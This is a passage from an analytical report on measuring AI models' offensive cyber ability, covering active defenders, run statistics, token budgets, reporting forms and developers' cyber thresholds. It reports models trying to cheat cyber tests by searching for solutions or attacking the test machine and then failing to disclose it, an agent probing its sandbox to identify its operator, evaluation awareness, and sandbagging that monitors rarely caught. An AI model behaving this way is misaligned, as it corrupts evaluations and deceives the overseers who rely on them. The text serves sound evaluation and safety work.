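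Active defenders also make results more variable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that defensive coverage differs from run to run and that single runs are not enough to assess it, although most of their own results come from single runs. Scores also depend on the defenders' skill. If one laboratory reports that a model succeeded in 20% of its attacks and another reports 70%, the first may have hired better defenders.

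The main argument for adding defenders is that ranges without them no longer separate the strongest models. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that both Astra models beat AISI's hardest range with a perfect success rate, which a more capable successor could not improve on. Static ranges also don't test whether a model can adapt when someone closes off its route, a skill that real attackers need.

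Stricter patching, starting the attacker outside the network or penalizing alerts would also make a test harder, with less variation than active defenders. A frozen defender will eventually become too easy as well, and updating it breaks the comparison with earlier results. The defended experiments so far used attackers that are now old. Opus 4.6 did not complete The Last Ones in any of AISI's ten attempts, so its failures against AI defenders are weak evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

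The objections justify controlling the defender carefully, but not leaving defenders out. A test without a response, however repeatable, doesn't measure what matters for a claim about organisations that respond to attacks. A static range is better when the claim is only that a new model outperforms an old one, as long as the range can still distinguish the two.

Evaluators can limit the cost by testing in stages. They start without a defender, and if the model often succeeds, they add a frozen AI defender and score its downtime. They then repeat a few runs with human professionals who don't know whether or when an attack will come. If the professionals stop far more or far fewer attacks than it did, the AI defender is a poor substitute for them, and evaluators should adjust its tools, authority or instructions before relying on its results.

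## Comparing defender conditions and reporting the result

Suppose a model completes a cyber range in 9 of 10 runs, but in 4 of 10 after the evaluator adds a defender. Before attributing the drop to the defender, the evaluator has to rule out luck and other changes in the test.

### Changing one control at a time

To measure the effect of one defensive control, the evaluator runs the model against a baseline condition, changes only that control, and runs the model again with the same scaffold, tools, budget and starting access. The difference between the two success rates estimates what the control does to this attacker on this network. The evaluator should mix runs from the two conditions in random order, because if all the baseline runs come first, a server that slows down in the second week will look like an effect of the defence.

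Evaluators need to take as much care with the scaffold as with the model. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes a test on 40 MHBench networks in which Claude Sonnet 4 reached critical data on 3 with an older scaffold and on 37 with a newer one, Incalmo. Incalmo lets the model choose broad actions, such as scanning or moving to another machine, and passes the details to specialised agents. Incalmo's designers ran the comparison themselves, but other evidence also suggests that scaffolds matter. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that only Claude Mythos finished Booz Allen's live network test until a cheap piece of software closed the gap between the models. If an evaluator upgraded the scaffold between the baseline and defended runs, the upgrade could hide the effect of almost any defence.

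The attacker should beat the baseline only some of the time. Against a model that always succeeds, a new control might double the length of the attack but leave the success rate at 100%. If the evaluator can't find a suitable baseline, the time and tokens the model needs to reach the goal are better measures than its success rate.

A control can also make no difference because the attack never reached it. In one of their April sessions, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put the defending agent on a database machine, and the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags, the same number as with no defender. The attacker had never got into that part of the network, so the session provides almost no evidence about how well the agent defends a database. Evaluators should record in how many runs the attack reached each control.

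### When controls depend on each other

Segmentation slows an attacker, but only a responder can use the extra time, so the benefit of each control can depend on whether the other is present. The invented success rates below show how this affects a comparison.

| | No responder | Responder |
|---|---|---|
| Flat network | 95% | 80% |
| Segmented network | 90% | 30% |

An evaluator who added one control at a time to the flat, unwatched network would measure a drop of 5 points for segmentation and 15 for the responder. They might then expect about 20 points from the two together, but the real drop is 65. The other 45 points are the interaction between the controls:

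(30 − 80) − (90 − 95) = −45

Measuring an interaction takes all four combinations, which is called a two-by-two design.

Starting with every control on and removing one at a time would have shown that both controls matter here, since removing either raises the success rate to at least 80%. But this method is misleading when two controls block the same route. If MFA and a firewall rule would each stop an attacker from using a stolen password, removing only one changes nothing, so both look useless.

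Testing every combination of the five parts of a defender condition, at two settings each, takes 32 conditions. Ten runs of each would cost about $54,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. A cheaper plan, at about $20,000, tests 12 conditions: the baseline, the baseline plus each control, the full set, and the full set minus each control. The evaluator can then reserve two-by-two designs for pairs of controls that are likely to interact, either because one supplies something the other needs or because both block the same route. Detection and response are an obvious pair. Patching and segmentation are another, because an unpatched server matters only if the attacker can reach it.

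Estimating an interaction takes more runs than estimating a single difference, because the estimate includes random error from all four cells. With ten runs per cell, the 45-point interaction above would have a 95% margin of error of about 44 points. With 40 runs per cell, the margin would be about 22 points.

### How many runs a comparison needs

When a model succeeds in all *n* of its runs, the lower limit on its success rate is the rate that would produce an unbroken string of successes only 5% of the time:

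*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

The upper limit after *n* failures is 1 minus the same number. Both are one-sided 95% limits.

| Runs | If all succeed, the rate is at least | If all fail, the rate is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 12 | 78% | 22% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs give a lower limit of 76%, which falls to 66% if the run that an infrastructure fault cut short counts as a failure. Because excluding a single run can move the limit by ten points, evaluators should write their rules for excluding runs before they see any results.

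Exclusions can matter far more than that. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times on a commercial training network, lost connections and frozen tools ended eight of the runs before it had captured more than one of the 27 flags. They reported the best run, which captured eight flags. An average over all ten runs would mostly have measured the reliability of the connection.

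Comparing two conditions takes more runs than measuring one. In the opening example, the model succeeded in 9 of 10 runs without the defender and 4 of 10 with it. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.057, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. This is the probability that chance alone would split the 13 successes at least this unevenly if the defender made no difference. So ten runs per condition can be too few to establish that a defender had any effect, even when the observed success rate falls by more than half.

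Reporting that the defender made no difference would be just as wrong. Newcombe's method, a common approximation, puts the true drop between 8 and 75 percentage points, and that range is more informative than the p-value. The range excludes zero even though the p-value is above 0.05 because Fisher's test is the more conservative of the two methods with small samples. With 20 runs per condition and the same rates, the p-value would have been 0.002.

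Adding runs until the p-value drops below 0.05 makes the comparison unfair, because each extra check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a free tool, optstop, that applies stopping rules set in advance. It ends a series of runs when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing, and it requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, since the test may be meant to detect a single rare success. In AISI's trials, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%. Those trials used public benchmarks such as mathematics questions, so the reduction would probably be smaller on a range with a dozen long runs per model.

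### Many runs on one network

All of these limits apply to one network, as its designers built it. If an administrator's password happens to be in a readable file, it is there in every run, and you could not learn from a thousand runs that most similar companies don't have such a file. The 78% limit for GPT-6.2 Astra applies only to Zero Energy, with its router error.

Success can vary widely between networks. Given an hour on each of MHBench's undefended networks, Claude Opus 4.6 captured every flag on four of the smaller ones, but only 67% and 32% of the flags on two larger ones.

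For an evaluator who tests *k* networks *m* times each, the variance of the average success rate is

*B*/*k* + *W*/(*k* × *m*)

where *B* is the variance between networks and *W* is the average variance between runs on the same network. More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose the true success rates on networks of some kind average 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

| Design | Total runs | Typical error in the average |
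|---|---|---|
| 1 network, 40 runs | 40 | 31 points |
| 1 network, 10,000 runs | 10,000 | 30 points |
| 10 networks, 4 runs each | 40 | 11 points |

Ten networks cost much more to build than one, but the evaluator can reduce the cost by varying the layout, passwords and software of a single design. These variants resemble each other more than real companies' networks do, so the true error will be larger than the table suggests. The analysis must also account for which runs share a network. AISI has published HiBayES, a statistical tool for grouped results of this kind.

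### How the budget changes a comparison

A token budget that is large enough for the baseline may be too small for the defended condition. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If a new control made every run use 50% more tokens, the median would rise to about 110 million, and at least half the runs would fail under a 100-million-token limit. The control would appear to have halved the success rate, even though it had only made the runs longer.

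The token limit can greatly affect results. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens. On AISI's short tasks, leading models given 2.5 million tokens had an 80% success rate on work that takes a human expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they reached the same success rate on work that takes about 14 hours. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first.

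Stronger models also gain more from a larger budget. Yan reports that on ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview produced 157 exploits when given two hours and 204 when given six, while Opus 4.6 stopped improving within the first half hour. A budget based on when an older model stops improving may therefore be far too small for its successor.

Each further gain in success rate takes more tokens than the last. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens increased the share of AISI's tasks solved by about 8 percentage points. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off at some budget for models from every period it examined.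 But Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so an evaluator can't assume a model has levelled off without checking.

The check needs no extra runs because each log records how many tokens the model had used when it reached the goal. The evaluator can use these counts to work out the success rate at every smaller budget and draw a curve for each condition. If the defended curve is still climbing at the limit, the control has delayed the attacker but may not have stopped it. If the curve flattened well before the limit and stayed below the baseline, the control probably blocked some attacks outright. The method is less reliable if the model knew its limit, because it might have used its tokens differently under a smaller one.

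Irregular's preferred measure, cost per success, also works well for comparing defences. It is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $170, a success costs about $189 when 9 runs in 10 succeed and $425 when 4 in 10 do. A criminal who has to make a profit may care more about that increase than about the success rate, but a hostile state probably would not.

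### Faults that spoil a comparison

| Fault | Effect on the comparison | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| A control was never on | The control seems useless | It records no events, even when the model does things it should flag |
| The model took an unintended route | The defences seem weaker than they are | Successful runs skip expected stages or touch systems outside the range |
| The defender locked itself out | The attacker meets no response, or nobody can reach the machines | The defender's logins fail just after it changes a setting; service checks fail |
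| The budget was too small for the harder condition | The defences seem stronger than they are | Failed runs end at the limit while still making progress |
| The model recognised the test | Could go either way | Comments or searches about the evaluator or the scoring, but often nothing |

If a log shows no alerts, the control may have been off or the model may have done nothing to trigger it. Before and after each run, the evaluator should take a harmless action that the control should flag and confirm that an alert appears. Checking at the same time that the defender can still log in everywhere would catch cases where the defender has locked itself out, as happened in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*.

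Models try unintended routes often enough to distort a comparison. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked sometimes tried to get around the rules of a cyber task, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the machine that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These figures count attempts and are minimums, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no attempt has inflated a result it has published.

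One successful shortcut can create a false difference between results. On the commercial training network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that a team of agents captured 19 of the 27 flags, while a single agent captured 14. But the agent team had looked up published solutions, and when the researchers excluded the flags it got that way, its total was also 14. Shortcuts could distort a comparison of defences in the same way if a model tries them more often when the intended route gets harder. Evaluators should therefore report shortcut attempts separately for each condition.

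Asking the model whether it cheated doesn't work well. The models in AISI's study often didn't disclose cheating, either when asked or in their written reasoning. To detect it, AISI combines an automated monitor with people who read the transcripts.

The hardest fault to detect is a model recognising that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test might hold back or search for a planted path that no real company would have. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures. OpenAI lists awareness of being evaluated among the limitations of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra, and says that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A transcript with no mention of a test is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one. A better check is to test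 the model on two versions of the same network, one with obvious signs of simulation (such as machines named "target-1") and one without. If the success rates differ, recognising the test probably affects the model's performance.

### A reporting form

AISI and Irregular want evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a starved one. Readers need the same detail about the defences, including any gap between the design and what the model actually met. The form below covers both. **The test in it is invented, as are all its figures.**

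| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Question | How much does an active defender lower Model X's chance of taking over a mid-sized accountancy firm's network? |
| Reference defender | British accountancy firms with 200 to 500 staff, at the median of an industry survey |
| Model and safeguards | Model X, pre-release version; misuse classifiers off |
| Scaffold and tools | One agent with standard security tools, the same in both conditions |
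| Budget | 200 million tokens or 48 hours; 2 of the 14 failed runs ended at a limit |
| Internet access | None; stored manuals and software dated 1 October |
| Starting access | An ordinary employee's computer; checks before and after each run matched the plan |
| Patching | Most machines five weeks behind, two servers 14 months behind |
| Hardening | No default passwords; exploit mitigations and Credential Guard on; one software account with needless permissions |
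| Network layout | One domain, three zones, one permitted crossing into the server zone |
| Detection | Endpoint protection that blocks, plus central logs; about ten false alarms a day from simulated users |
| Response | Baseline: none. Comparison: a frozen AI defender that can isolate machines, gets no warning of attacks and acts 15 minutes after an alert |
| Alert penalty | None; the instructions tell the model that defenders may respond |
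| Planted path | One, which a human expert completed before testing |
| Known departures from real firms | No cloud services; simulated users never answer messages |
| Runs | 20 per condition, in random order; one replaced after a server crash, under a rule set in advance |
| Success without the defender | 17 of 20 (95% interval: 62% to 97%) |
| Success with the defender | 9 of 20 (95% interval: 23% to 68%) |
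| Difference | 40 points (95% interval: 10 to 62; p = 0.019) |
| Median time and cost of a success | 11 hours and $140 without the defender; 19 hours and $230 with it |
| Services available to staff | 99% of the time without the defender, 96% with it |
| Log review | An automated monitor, and two people who read every transcript; one attempted shortcut in each condition, neither successful |
| Scope | One network, so the intervals don't cover differences between firms |

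## Using the result in a threshold decision

A completed form reports how a model did against one set of defences. Deciding whether the model has crossed a capability threshold depends on which defenders the threshold is about, and the published thresholds give little guidance on this.

### What the thresholds name as the target

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of the Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks describe the danger very differently.

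OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can either find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. The next level down, High, covers zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", or meaningful help with "complex, stealthy" intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework also includes automated end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets" at this level.

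The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold. It listed cyber operations as an area to investigate, with examples including chains of zero-day exploits and large network intrusions that are hard to detect. In the May 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, one level covered automated attacks on organisations with a limited security posture, which an evaluator could test on a weakly defended cyber range. The February 2025 version included a level for models that make high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. In the September 2025 version, the level instead depended on whether a model's help with such attacks would add expected harm on a severe scale.

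| Threshold | Target it names | Is "hardened" defined? | Detection or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Well-defended systems"; "reasonably hardened targets"; companies and industrial sites | No | Only through the word "stealthy" |
| OpenAI, Critical (exploits) | Many hardened, real-world critical systems | No | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, Critical (attacks) | Hardened targets | No | Not mentioned |
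| Anthropic, May 2025 | None | Word not used | Only through "hard to detect" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None, only high-impact attacks | Word not used | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's lower level refers to stealth, but its higher level doesn't. That omission makes sense for the exploit criterion, because an attacker can write an exploit on their own computer, where the target's security team can't see it. But it leaves a gap in the attack criterion. Breaking into a hardened network that nobody watches could count as a "cyberattack against a hardened target", and so could breaking into one with a good security operations center, though these are very different achievements.

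Developers revise these documents, so anyone who says that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold should name the version.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI took precautions with Astra before it had determined whether the model met the Critical threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, announced that after a few days of tests the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later.

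Most of the evidence concerns the exploit criterion. OpenAI had stopped using its own CTFs and another older benchmark because they were saturated. It relied on newer benchmarks and on tests in which experts watched Astra attack real products but gave it no ideas. They did give Astra the products' source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. In the browser test described earlier, Astra's finished attack ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In a second test, against the kernel of a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

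The word "many" in the threshold is hard to check, partly because the threshold doesn't give a number. The expert tests covered a browser and an operating system, and OpenAI withheld the product names and detailed configurations because some systems may still be unpatched. Astra also found zero-days in other software, but OpenAI doesn't describe all of it as hardened. The rating is still reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily tested software and nearly every critical organisation uses them. A model that can defeat both could probably find flaws in specialised products that far fewer researchers have examined.

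The main evidence for the attack criterion in September came from Irregular. Astra completed 9 of Irregular's 10 long simulated operations at least once. OpenAI did not state which criterion it considered met, but its plain-language summary of the rating closely follows the exploit criterion.

Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the rating describes what Astra can do with suitable tools and access. What an ordinary customer can get it to do depends on the safeguards. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse more requests. It also screens conversations with a fast classifier, which passes suspicious ones to a second model that can block the answer. For riskier uses, another classifier monitors Astra's internal activity and can pause the output while a further check runs. OpenAI tried to defeat these safeguards itself and found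 new ways to get help with writing exploits, which it then tried to close. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

### The GPT-6.2 models and AISI's support

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that both new models, including the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, meet the Critical threshold. This was expected, since GPT-6 Astra was already Critical and OpenAI's tests showed the new models to be the most capable it had released for cybersecurity. OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to trick in some respects, and it changed how they respond to high-risk requests. Approved security users could get a version that refuses less.

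AISI's Zero Energy results, published two weeks later, supported the rating under the other criterion. According to Thesis9, AISI considers them evidence that the models can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

The test fits parts of that criterion well, because the models had a goal but no hints and did original research to find a path that nobody had planted. "End-to-end" is more doubtful, because the router error let the models skip the break-in. "Hardened" is also disputable, since the range lacked Credential Guard and recent patches. AISI's support is therefore strong evidence that the models can plan and complete a long attack inside a network, but weaker evidence that they meet the full criterion.

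GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed every run on the Zero Energy range. If Sol had also completed the range, these results would have been no reason to place the Astra models at a higher level than Sol.

### Whether the findings conflict

Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both findings concern GPT-6 Astra and software targets, so they conflict more directly than the findings of Irregular and AISI do.

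| | Kind of target | What is known about "hardened" |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert tests | A browser and an operating system | Official stable release of the browser; "hardened configuration" of the operating system |
| Irregular's tests | Real software and hardware | "Fully hardened" not defined |
| AISI's Zero Energy | A company network | Stronger controls than The Last Ones, with some protections missing and nobody responding |

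The test conditions could explain the difference. OpenAI's browser attack took 41 hours in total, with web access and dozens of helper agents, whereas Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. Irregular may also have used harder targets. Gooding treats the two as separate evaluations that readers shouldn't conflate. The results are logically consistent, since Astra can beat some hardened products, as OpenAI showed, and still fail against some of the others that Irregular tested.

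Irregular's finding casts some doubt on "many", but how much depends on how many fully hardened targets it tested, which Irregular didn't publish. Suppose they were the seven hardest challenges, none of which Astra solved. Even if those seven were a random sample of hardened systems, Astra might still be able to beat up to 35% of such systems, by the 95% limit used earlier for failed runs. A third of the world's hardened critical systems would certainly be "many". If Irregular had tested 59 and Astra had failed on all of them, the limit would fall to 5%, and OpenAI would have a harder case to make.

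Irregular could settle much of this by publishing how many targets were fully hardened and which protections each one had, without naming the products. It could then test those targets again with OpenAI's budget and helper agents.

AISI's result conflicts with neither, because it concerns the hardening of a whole network, not of single products.

### One body of evidence under four baselines

The table applies the evidence about the two Astra models to four possible meanings of the target. Zero Energy belongs in the third row because it had automated endpoint protection, although nobody read the alerts.

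| Defenders the threshold has in mind | Can the models find and exploit new software flaws? | Can the models take over a company network unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes, since they can do it against stronger software | Yes, since they beat Zero Energy |
| Hardened, unwatched | Yes for two products; no for Irregular's fully hardened targets | Probably, unless Zero Energy's missing protections or router error decided the result |
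| Hardened, with automated detection | As above for writing the exploit; no evidence on using it unnoticed | Probably, if detection only blocks actions; no evidence if an alert counts as defeat |
| Hardened, with active defenders | As above for writing the exploit; no evidence on using it | No evidence |

Readers who agree on every test result can still disagree about the rating, because it depends on what "hardened targets" means. If the term covers the second row, they can call GPT-6.2 Astra Critical under the attack criterion with fair confidence, but if a hardened organisation must have a working SOC, the question remains open.

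The closest evidence for the last cell comes from the older Claude Opus 4.6. In every run, it got into one network defended by AI agents and was kept out of another or held at its edge. The answer would probably depend on the network, but these runs don't show how the Astra models would do.

An empty cell doesn't show that the model is safe. A developer that restricts a model whenever it can't rule out that the model meets the threshold, as OpenAI did in August, would apply safeguards in all four rows. A developer that waits for proof that the model meets it would release the model unrestricted in the fourth row. The rule for handling missing evidence can therefore matter as much as the baseline, and a framework should state both.

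OpenAI could add one sentence to its attack criterion so that evaluators know which range to build. The sentence could specify, for example, that the target has current patches, separate administrator accounts and endpoint protection, and that a team responds to serious alerts within an hour. OpenAI could also set a separate, lower level for the same network without the team.

### Acting too early and acting too late

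Safeguards have a cost even when the model really is dangerous, because they also get in the way of defenders. Let *p* be the probability that the model is as dangerous as the threshold describes, *L* the damage it would do without safeguards, *s* the share of that damage the safeguards prevent, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including help that defenders lose. The safeguards are worth having if

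*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the damage would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it. They are then worthwhile if the probability of the damage is above 4%. But if attackers could easily switch to an unrestricted model of similar ability, the safeguards might prevent only 5% of the damage, and the probability would have to exceed 40%. The case for restricting a model therefore weakens as unrestricted models approach its level of ability.

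OpenAI published figures that help estimate *C*. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious. With Daybreak Blue, an access level for approved defenders, it completed 92%. For authorised red-team work, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. A security team without approval therefore lost nearly all of Astra's help with these tasks, although the model would still review and patch code.

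Much of that loss was temporary for those who could get approval. OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidise access for frontline defenders, starting mainly with American organisations such as utilities, community banks and local governments. On 5 November, nine weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model built to find flaws and develop fixes. A small foreign company with no security staff to apply for access probably waited longer and may have needed the help more.

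Acting too late could do far more harm than acting too early. The scenarios OpenAI plans for include an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. A developer can't recall a working exploit once thousands of attackers have copied it, whereas it can relax a refusal rule in an afternoon. These differences favour acting early, provided the developer then gives defenders access quickly.

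Acting only when a model reaches the top threshold may also be too late to prevent some harms. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and it was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The models that got into a real company's systems were therefore below Critical, or at least had not been rated Critical.

Deliberate underperformance makes it harder to trust a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to hide that it was doing badly on purpose, monitors that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one benchmark and none on another. Gooding quotes OpenAI's admission that it "would likely be unable to catch" such behaviour reliably. This doesn't undermine the Critical rating, since holding back can only make a model look weaker than it is. But the next model that scores below a threshold may have held back, and evaluators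 would need evidence other than its written reasoning to find out.

### Pricing each stage of an attack

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way to judge cyber risk that doesn't depend on a single pass-or-fail result. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and identified seven typical attack chains. They looked for the stages of each chain that take attackers the most time, skill or money, then tested whether AI could reduce those demands. They also noted that most existing tests neglected evasion and keeping long-term access.

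On this view, a model becomes dangerous by removing bottlenecks. If attackers can already find targets cheaply, automating that step hardly changes what they can do, but making exploits cheap to write could change a lot. The example below uses invented costs to show the calculation for one attack.

| Stage | Cost without the model | Cost with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | $2,000 | $200 |
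| Writing an exploit | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Moving through the network | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Avoiding detection | $40,000 | $38,000 |
| Total | $102,000 | $44,200 |

The model makes three stages of the attack ten times cheaper, but the whole attack only about 2.3 times cheaper, because avoiding detection now accounts for most of the cost. If nobody is watching the target organisation, the attacker can skip that stage, and the model cuts the total from $62,000 to $6,200. Google DeepMind's February 2025 threshold is a tenfold reduction in cost, which this model would meet if the target were unwatched but fall well short of if it were watched. A cost-based threshold therefore needs a stated defender condition just as much as a pass-or-fail threshold does.

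The method still has several advantages. Failed runs are useful because they show which stages the model completed and what those stages cost. The method can also distinguish between models that succeed every time, such as the two Astra models on Zero Energy, where the newer one cost less than half as much per run. Finally, it shows defenders where to spend. In the example, better detection would increase the attacker's largest remaining cost.

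The method's weakness is that the "without" column is often a guess, because few people know what an attack costs a criminal group today. Some attackers could not have bought a zero-day at any price, so the reduction can't be calculated for them. A hostile state with a large budget may hardly notice the saving. The method also still requires a pass-or-fail decision, because somebody has to decide how large a reduction is too large.

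OpenAI uses similar reasoning when it plans safeguards, asking whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. A developer could use both methods together, with a pass-or-fail test to decide when to add safeguards and a cost analysis to decide which stages of an attack to restrict most.

### Freezing or updating the baseline

A threshold written in 2023 may refer to defences that look weak by 2027. The developer can keep using the 2023 defences or raise the standard as real organisations improve theirs.

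A frozen baseline makes a developer's results easier to trust. A developer free to redefine "hardened" could raise the standard just as its own model is about to reach it, and so avoid costly safeguards. Freezing the baseline also lets outsiders compare models from different years and laboratories on the same terms.

Defenders also improve unevenly. Software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, but the patches helped only those who installed them. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses. If a developer had raised its baseline to match the best-defended organisations, a model could have fallen below the threshold while remaining dangerous to most of the country.

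The case for updating is that a threshold is meant to predict harm. If most critical organisations adopted better defences, a model that could beat only the old ones would cause less damage, and restricting it would deprive defenders of help for little benefit. Martin reported in September that there had not yet been a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the rise in patches. This is consistent with defences keeping up, but it might also be that attackers had not yet adopted the new tools.

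A frozen range that every new model beats also can't show whether the newest one threatens organisations that have since strengthened their defences.

When defences have improved because defenders used a restricted model, the developer should test whether those defences hold against an attacker who has the unrestricted model before relaxing the restrictions. Suppose defenders use the model for a year, fix thousands of flaws and become much harder to attack. If the developer concluded that the model was no longer dangerous and lifted the restrictions, attackers would gain access to it too, perhaps before slower organisations had installed the fixes.

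OpenAI's wording does neither openly. It gives no date or definition for "hardened", so the meaning can change with each reader's idea of good security. This is worse than either option because nobody can tell whether a later model faced the same standard.

Evaluators should freeze the baseline by default, with a date and a full description, and review it once a year. Somebody other than the developer should approve any change, using field data on what the reference defenders do. For at least one cycle after a change, evaluators should report results under both the old and new baselines, so that readers can see whether a model dropped below the threshold because it was weaker or because the baseline had changed.

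### The NCSC's response to Zero Energy

Some decisions must be made before evidence about active defenders is available. On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published its results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It told organisations to reassess their cyber risk, and called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports. The NCSC advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours.

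Zero Energy had no security team, so the NCSC could not tell from it how the models would do against an organisation that responds. The advice was still sensible. Removing an unneeded service from the internet helps against every kind of attacker, including those using the noisy AI frameworks that the NCSC had described a week earlier. Waiting for a version with defenders could also have delayed the advice by months, since AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. If an organisation tightens its defences and later finds it didn't need to, it has lost some money and staff time.

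The recommendations rest more on what the NCSC already knew about real attacks than on the Zero Energy test. Because of the router error, the models never had to break in from the internet, which is the stage that reducing exposure makes harder. Fast patching closes known flaws, so it would not have stopped the models where they relied on unknown flaws or poor settings.

The median organisation in Verizon's data took 43 days to patch a flaw that attackers were already exploiting, so many organisations would have to reorganise how they test and install updates to patch within hours. A hurried patch can also break a hospital's booking system, just as an intruder can. An organisation that can afford only faster patching or an overnight security team, but not both, can't learn from Zero Energy which would have done more to stop GPT-6.2 Astra.
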